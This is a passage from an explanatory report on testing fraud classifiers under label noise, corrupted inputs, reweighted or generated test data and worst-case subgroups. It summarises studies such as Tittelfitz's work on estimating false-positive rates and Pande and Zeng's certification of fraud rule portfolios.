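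The new guidance does not require banks to use any particular test. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

The European Central Bank is more specific, but its guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 (ECB, 2025), covers the models that banks use, with its permission, for credit risk, counterparty credit risk and market risk, rather than fraud. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the guide's section on machine learning requires banks to validate such models on both cases kept out of training (out-of-sample data) and cases from a later period (out-of-time data). Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models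 (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* reports that a June 2026 update removed only material on an unrelated credit measure. A euro-area bank that uses machine learning to calculate its credit risk under these rules therefore has to test the model on data from a later period, but the requirement does not cover its fraud classifier.

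## Deliberately noisy and shifted test sets

Because a time split can't test changes that haven't happened yet, some teams alter test data on purpose to see how a classifier copes with errors or with new conditions. The result is often called a "noisy" test set, but the word covers four different things:

- label errors that are already there, such as a fraud that nobody disputed
- labels that a researcher flips on purpose
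- inputs that a researcher corrupts on purpose, for example by deleting the device number from some payments
- test data that a researcher reweights or generates to imitate a different population

Wrong labels in a test set don't change any fraud score. They change only the answers that the team compares the scores with.

### Errors that are already in the labels

Suppose that 200 of 100,000 payments are frauds, and a classifier catches 150 of them with 100 false alarms. Now suppose that 40 of the frauds carry the label "genuine". The measured performance depends on which 40:

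| | Correct labels | 40 at random | 40 that the classifier missed | 40 that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled frauds | 200 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Labelled frauds caught | 150 | 120 | 150 | 110 |
| Precision | 60% | 48% | 60% | 44% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 94% | 69% |
| False-positive rate | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.14% |

Card companies probably come closest to the third column, because investigators check the cards that the classifier flags. Fraud that the classifier misses can therefore stay labelled as legitimate, which makes recall look better than it is. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes similar one-sided errors in company fraud, where labellers can't find every violation in time. The chance of an error there depends on the company and those connected to it, so the errors aren't random.

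Label errors in a test set can also hide an improvement. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to clean the labels of 870,514 apps. Three detection methods agreed on 7,598 suspicious labels, but removing or flipping them in the training data never raised AUC. One reason is that these labels made up less than 1% of the data. Another is that the test set contained the same kinds of error, so some correct predictions were scored as wrong.

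### Estimating the false-positive rate with wrong labels

In account registration, the errors often fall on cases that the classifier flags. A fraudster may open an account that looks suspicious and then abandon it, so the company never sees the behaviour that would confirm the fraud. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, studied this problem at Amazon Web Services, where teams set a threshold to keep the false-positive rate below a target. If a share h of the cases labelled genuine are really frauds, and the classifier flags a share r of those hidden frauds, then

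$$\text{measured false-positive rate} = (1-h)f + hr$$

where f is the true rate. With f at 1%, h at 5% and r at 39%, the measured rate is 2.9%. A team that believed this figure would raise its threshold and let more fraud through.

Relabelling the most suspicious "genuine" cases as fraud, to correct for missed frauds, can make a classifier look better than it is. Tittelfitz assumes that the team knows the true fraud rate, from expert checks on a sample or from past experience, and so knows how many cases to relabel. In the example with 40 random errors, the classifier flags 130 payments labelled genuine, of which 100 are real false alarms and 30 are hidden frauds. Suppose the team relabels the 40 with the highest scores, and 15 of these are frauds. This leaves 90 apparent false alarms, so the measured false-positive rate is 0.09%, which is too low. Measured recall is 160/200 = 80%, which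 is too high.

The mistakes do so much damage because the 25 genuine payments wrongly relabelled as fraud are all false alarms. If the team had instead relabelled 15 flagged frauds and 25 genuine payments that the classifier had not flagged, the measured rate would have been 0.115%. In general,

$$\text{true rate} - \text{estimated rate} = \frac{e}{1-\pi}\,(a-b)$$

where π is the fraud rate and e is the share of all cases that are genuine but relabelled as fraud. Because the total number of relabelled cases is right, e is also the share that are frauds still labelled genuine. The classifier flags a share a of the first group and a share b of the second. (The paper prints a different factor in front of the bracket, which would make the gap eight times too large in this example, but its theorem doesn't depend on that factor.) Relabelling by the classifier's own scores makes a as large and b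 as small as possible. Tittelfitz proves that, among methods that relabel the right number of cases and make equally many mistakes, this one gives the lowest estimate of the false-positive rate, and never one above the truth.

Tittelfitz's alternative is to train several small models on separate slices of the training data and let them vote on which labels are wrong. Their mistakes should be less closely tied to those of the classifier under test. The experiments also included CleanLab, a public tool that in this setting relabels a "genuine" case if it scores above the average labelled fraud. At a threshold where the true false-positive rate was 1%, the estimates were:

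| | Amazon accounts | IEEE-CIS payments | 2013 card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.07% |
| CleanLab | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.03% |
| Voting by small models | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.01% |
| Relabelling by the classifier's own scores | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.01% |

The effect is tiny on the 2013 card data because hidden frauds are rare there. But card teams need a false-positive rate closer to 0.1%, and at that rate 40 hidden frauds raise the measured rate by up to 40%, as in the worked example.

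Voting worked almost perfectly on the public datasets, where Tittelfitz had created the errors by switching 30% of fraud labels, mostly recent ones, to "genuine". On the Amazon data, where the errors were frauds that the company had actually discovered late, voting gave 0.2% instead of 1%. The datasets differ in other ways, including the fraud rate, but the contrast is a reason to distrust a cleaning method tested only on artificial errors.

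A team may not need such a method for the false-positive rate. In the worked example, investigators could check all 130 apparent false alarms and find the 30 frauds among them. Recall is harder to correct because the other hidden frauds are scattered among more than 99,000 payments.

### Why random label flips are a poor test

Researchers often create label noise by flipping every label with the same probability. When fraud is rare, this can produce a test set in which most payments labelled as fraud are genuine. If a researcher flips 1% of the labels in the example, two of the 200 frauds are relabelled as genuine and 998 of the 99,800 genuine payments are relabelled as fraud. About 83% of the 1,196 labelled frauds are then genuine payments. The classifier's measured recall falls from 75% to about 12.5%, and even a perfect classifier would score only 17%. In real data, most labelling errors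 are frauds labelled as genuine.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) includes a credit-fraud dataset with 20% uniform label noise. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, more than 99% of the transactions labelled as fraud would be legitimate.

Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, scale the noise to the size of the rarer class. At their 50% setting, a dataset with 0.2% fraud would have 0.1% of its labels flipped. That is much milder, but about a third of the transactions labelled as fraud would still be legitimate. The researchers worked at the telecoms company Orange and wanted to help its fraud team, but they used public datasets, partly because Orange didn't know all the true labels in its own data and so couldn't measure performance on that data.

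### What the Fault Lines benchmark found

Most studies of label noise put it in the training data and ask how well a model learns despite it. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, did this with 22 kinds of model on 15 datasets about subjects such as health, income and credit, but not fraud. They define six kinds of noise:

- random flips
- flips in cases with a certain feature
- flips in cases with two features at once
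- flips in cases with either of two features
- flips that become more or less common over time
- flips that are more common in one class than in the other

Their main experiments compare random flips with "biased" noise, which affects mostly one class within one group of people. These are average results for random flips, with accuracy first and AUC second:

| | No noise | 10–20% of labels flipped | 30–40% flipped |
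|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (many small decision trees) | 85.1 / 84.0 | 84.9 / 81.9 | 83.6 / 78.8 |
| FT Transformer (neural network) | 85.1 / 82.4 | 85.0 / 81.1 | 84.0 / 81.0 |
| ResNet (neural network) | 83.8 / 81.0 | 83.4 / 80.0 | 82.0 / 76.9 |
| SVM (linear model) | 83.4 / 78.3 | 81.2 / 76.4 | 78.1 / 71.8 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the best models withstand up to 40% random noise. That is true of accuracy, which falls by only 1.5 points for CatBoost, but CatBoost's AUC falls by more than five points. A fraud team would care more about AUC because it measures how well the model ranks cases.

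The biased noise flipped labels within the chosen group at a rate of 30%, or about 7% of all labels. ResNet's AUC fell by 4.4% on average, almost as much as when 30–40% of labels were flipped at random. Gaps in error rates between groups of people also widened, sometimes while accuracy hardly changed.

The kind of noise also affected which model looked best. Tree-based models were steadier under random flips. Under biased noise, the FT Transformer lost a third less AUC than XGBoost, and its best score beat XGBoost's on 10 of 13 datasets. A team that tests its models with noise unlike the kind found in use could therefore choose the wrong one.

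### The case for corrupting the inputs

The argument for noisy tests is stronger when the noise is in the inputs, because a live classifier receives incomplete and garbled records. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in tables, lists four common corruptions: random noise in numbers, missing values, numbers multiplied by some factor, and categories changed to "unknown" or to another category. Payment amounts could be multiplied by 100, for example, if a shop started sending them in cents instead of euros.

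In *ERP-RiskBench*, Mishra (2026) designed such tests for fraud and rule-breaking in company purchasing. One test set is the most recent 20% of the records. A second set contains kinds of fraud absent from training, records with 5–30% of values missing, vendors the model has never seen, and simulated drift in amounts and processing times.

The argument for using such a test to predict live performance rests on three assumptions.

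Live inputs can have more missing or incorrect fields than test inputs, depending on how the team built its test set. If the team saved each payment exactly as the live classifier received it, the test set already has the right proportion of missing fields. If it exported payments from an archive, staff may have filled in or corrected some fields later, which would make the test inputs cleaner than the live ones.

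A noisy test set predicts performance in use better when the added noise resembles the errors in live data. Suppose a classifier has 75% recall when it knows the device and 40% when it doesn't. If the device is missing from 30% of frauds, recall is 64.5%, but if it is missing from 2%, recall is 74.3%. Deleting the device field in a test shows that the classifier depends on it, but the team needs its live logs to know how much this lowers recall in use. Fields may also be missing for a reason. If fraudsters hide their device and genuine customers don't, a missing device is a sign of fraud, and deleting devices at random would remove that sign from the test.

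Researchers have studied this assumption more for labels than for inputs. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports that, on images, models do substantially worse with human labelling mistakes than with random flips. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) argues that errors from simple labelling rules are more realistic than random flips for tables and text too. Fraud teams use such rules, so applying an old blocking rule to the test payments and copying its mistakes might simulate label noise better.

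The best evidence is mostly against the idea that classifiers that withstand deliberately added noise do better in use. It comes from images, because nobody seems to have published a test of this for fraud. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added blur or simulated fog, while others used unaltered photographs from new sources.

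They first had to separate robustness from general quality. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses more but is still better on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore predicted each model's accuracy on the new photographs from its ordinary test accuracy, using the trend across standard models, and counted only the excess as robustness:

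$$\rho = \text{accuracy on new data} - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

Robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural changes weakly at best. But ordinary test accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs well, explaining between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation on four datasets.

Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images were partial exceptions. They had more of this robustness to small differences between video frames, but on average they were less accurate on those frames than the ordinary versions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some sets of artificial corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. For instance, robustness to artificial blur is a good predictor of robustness to real blur. This suggests that input noise is most useful when it copies a specific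 fault the team has seen.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) also found that accuracy on ordinary test data predicts accuracy on shifted data, using the same 15 tabular tasks that Jackson and colleagues later used. This finding weakens the case for a separate noisy test, but it may not apply to fraud, since the ranking of models for Bitcoin addresses reversed on later data.

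A bank with archived classifiers could test whether scores on corrupted data help predict later recall. It could score each classifier on clean and corrupted versions of the same old test set, then compare the later recall of classifiers with similar clean scores but different corrupted scores. If the corrupted scores don't help predict recall, the bank should still use corrupted inputs to find faults, but not to rank models.

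### Reweighting and generating test data

If a team knows how the mix of cases will change, it can give more weight to the cases that will become common. Take the earlier example of 120 counterfeit-card frauds with 95% recall and 80 online frauds with 45% recall. If online fraud rises to 80% of the total, expected recall is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%. To calculate this from individual frauds, the team gives each counterfeit-card fraud a weight of 1/3 and each online fraud a weight of 2. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, and by the usual formula,

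$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{200^2}{120/9 + 80\times 4} = 120$$

so the 200 frauds are worth only about 120 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly if the new mix consists mainly of cases that were rare before.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate extra cases instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on the real test set.
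2. Choose the features whose distribution will change, and specify the new distribution.
3. Draw values of those features, and let the generative model fill in the other features and the label.
4. Score the classifier on the artificial cases.

If x_c stands for the chosen features, the method assumes that

$$p_{\text{new}}(x,y) = p_{\text{new}}(x_c)\;p_{\text{old}}(\text{everything else}\mid x_c)$$

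To simulate prior shift instead, the team puts the label in the place of x_c.

They tested this on data from cancer patients, training classifiers on US data and using the distribution of some features among UK patients to predict how well the classifiers would do in the UK. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 points for the ordinary US test set. Selecting US patients to match the UK mix gave an error of 18 points, and three methods that used complete but unlabelled UK records gave errors of 20 to 25 points. The classifiers also ranked in the right order on the artificial data.

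This result is impressive, but the method requires users to know which features will change and how, and it worked here because the rest of the data behaved similarly in both countries. In the earlier example, unusual payments double. If the cause is holiday shopping, recall is still 75%, but a generator that keeps the chance of fraud fixed for each kind of payment would predict 86%. Van Breugel and colleagues explicitly leave concept drift out of their method.

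Rare fraud is also hard to imitate. Ten thousand artificial frauds based on 200 real ones contain less information than ten thousand real frauds, so a margin of error that treats them all as real would be far too narrow. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the spread of the results as the margin, but they warn that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real cases. Generators of fraud data can also vary widely in quality, as they did for the bank account applications.

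Jesus and colleagues deliberately changed some versions of those applications. In one version, the features that change over time are related both to fraud and to a protected characteristic of the applicant. Testing on it can show whether a classifier becomes less fair as such features shift, but it provides little evidence of how likely such a shift is, because the researchers chose it.

### Worst-case subgroups

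A team that can't predict the new mix can look for the worst one. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this as the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population:

$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q:\ \text{share}\,\ge\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss}]$$

The team estimates the expected loss for each combination of chosen attributes, sorts the cases by that estimate and averages the loss over the worst fraction α. In the counterfeit-card example, if the losses come only from frauds and the attribute is the type of fraud, the worst 40% are the 80 online frauds. Their recall is 45%, exactly the recall that remained after counterfeiting disappeared. Setting α = 40% covers any new mix in which no type of fraud grows to more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its previous share of fraud.

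The same calculation can cover frauds that imitate ordinary purchases if the test set already contains some. In the earlier example, ordinary-looking frauds tripled from 25% to 75% of all frauds. With α at one third, the worst group contains the 50 ordinary-looking frauds, all of which the classifier misses, and about 17 others, all of which it catches. Recall in this group is 25%, the same as after the change.

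The result depends heavily on α and on the attributes. If the attributes are detailed enough to separate caught frauds from missed ones, any classifier with 75% recall has a worst-case recall of zero at α = 25%. The worst case can also be implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which an unrestricted search finds a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. The paper restricts the search to plausible changes, but someone has to decide which changes are plausible.

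Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that matters. In a study of dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner, they used α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The error in the worst 5% was up to six times the average for all four kinds of model they compared, so switching between those models would not have solved the problem.

Li and colleagues' other example shows that a worst-case score can help to choose a model for later data. Four classifiers of satellite images had 59–61% accuracy on images from 2003–2013. The one with the best worst-case score on those images was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On images from 2016–2018, the CLIP model had 56% accuracy and the others had 51–53%. This is better evidence than most noise tests can provide, but it is only one choice among four models,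 and Li and colleagues already expected CLIP to be robust because of earlier research.

The main obstacle to measuring worst-group recall for fraud is that the groups are small. Suppose a team divides 200 frauds into ten groups of 20, and true recall is 75% in every group. Chance alone would make the worst group's measured recall about 60%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports the same problem in patient data, where small groups and rare events made the estimates imprecise. A team can reduce the problem by finding the worst group in one set of frauds and measuring its recall in another.

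### Fraud rules under a simulated shift

The most recent of these fraud studies, *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (Pande and Zeng, 2026), tests sets of rules rather than a classifier. Pande and Zeng work at Socure, which sells identity checks. In their setting, a client demands a minimum precision (60% or 75%) or a minimum recall (30% or 50%). The team then chooses up to four of ten candidate rules and flags any case that matches at least one.

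There are 385 combinations, so the best one on validation data may have scored highest by luck. Pande and Zeng approve a combination only if a lower confidence limit, corrected for all 385 choices, is above the client's minimum. For example, a combination with 100 alerts would need at least 78 to be correct to meet a 60% precision requirement. If the team had considered only one combination, 69 would have been enough.

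They tested this on 6,400 artificial datasets, some of which had weaker fraud scores in the final test than in the validation data. The averages of their 16 groups of results are:

| How the team chooses | Approves a combination | Approved combinations that miss the minimum | Approves one that meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 93% | 49% | 47% |
| Score at least 5 points above the minimum | 90% | 43% | 53% |
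| Corrected confidence limit | 61% | 20% | 50% |

The confidence limit cut failures by 29.1 percentage points compared with the best validation score, but it also cut approvals by 31.7 points. The five-point margin produced the most successful approvals, but its failure rate was more than twice that of the confidence limit. The better choice depends on whether a failure costs the client more than having no rules.

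In a separate test with no shift and 15,000 validation cases, the confidence limit approved a combination 90.2% of the time, and none of the 2,887 approved combinations missed the minimum. In the main experiment, about a fifth of approved combinations missed it. Using the full validation sample instead of half made approvals more common, but failures also rose by 3.1 points on average. The limit protects against lucky validation scores but, as Pande and Zeng acknowledge, not against a change in the data.

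Some failures may come from the labels instead. In half of the settings of the larger simulation, the researchers flipped each label with a 5% probability. At their lower fraud rate of 3%, this means that 63% of the cases labelled as fraud are actually legitimate. Even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of only 37%, below the 50% that some clients demanded.

Pande and Zeng also tried the method on the synthetic bank account applications, training on six months, validating on the seventh and testing on the eighth. The rules were allowed to flag up to 5% of genuine applicants, but the chosen combinations flagged less than 0.02% of them and caught less than 1% of frauds. The model that Jesus and colleagues trained and tested on synthetic applications caught 56% of frauds at a false-positive rate of 5%. The method had only five candidate rules to choose from, and a confidence limit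 can't make up for poor rules. They say that none of their results estimates performance on real transactions.

### Which failures each test can reveal

| Test | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking existing labels | Hidden frauds, and errors in measured precision or recall | How later payments will differ |
| Flipping training labels | How much a kind of labelling error harms learning | Performance on new kinds of fraud |
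| Flipping test labels | How much labelling errors distort a metric | Any weakness in the classifier itself |
| Corrupting inputs | Dependence on fields that may be missing or wrong | Frauds with complete, accurate records that look genuine |
| Reweighting or generating cases | The effect of a specified change in the mix | A change in fraud that the team did not specify |
| Searching for the worst subgroup | Known kinds of fraud that the classifier handles badly | Frauds unlike any in the test set |
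| Adding an invented kind of fraud | Whether the classifier catches that invention | Whether real fraudsters will do something similar |

Reweighting the test data to match the 7% of cases that caseworkers ordinarily flagged would have shown Amsterdam that its welfare model's threshold was too low. The classifiers' collapse on the Bitcoin data would have been harder to predict. With labels for the type of crime, a worst-case test might have shown that the classifiers relied on one dark market, but no reweighting of the old transactions could have shown how criminals would move their money after that market closed.
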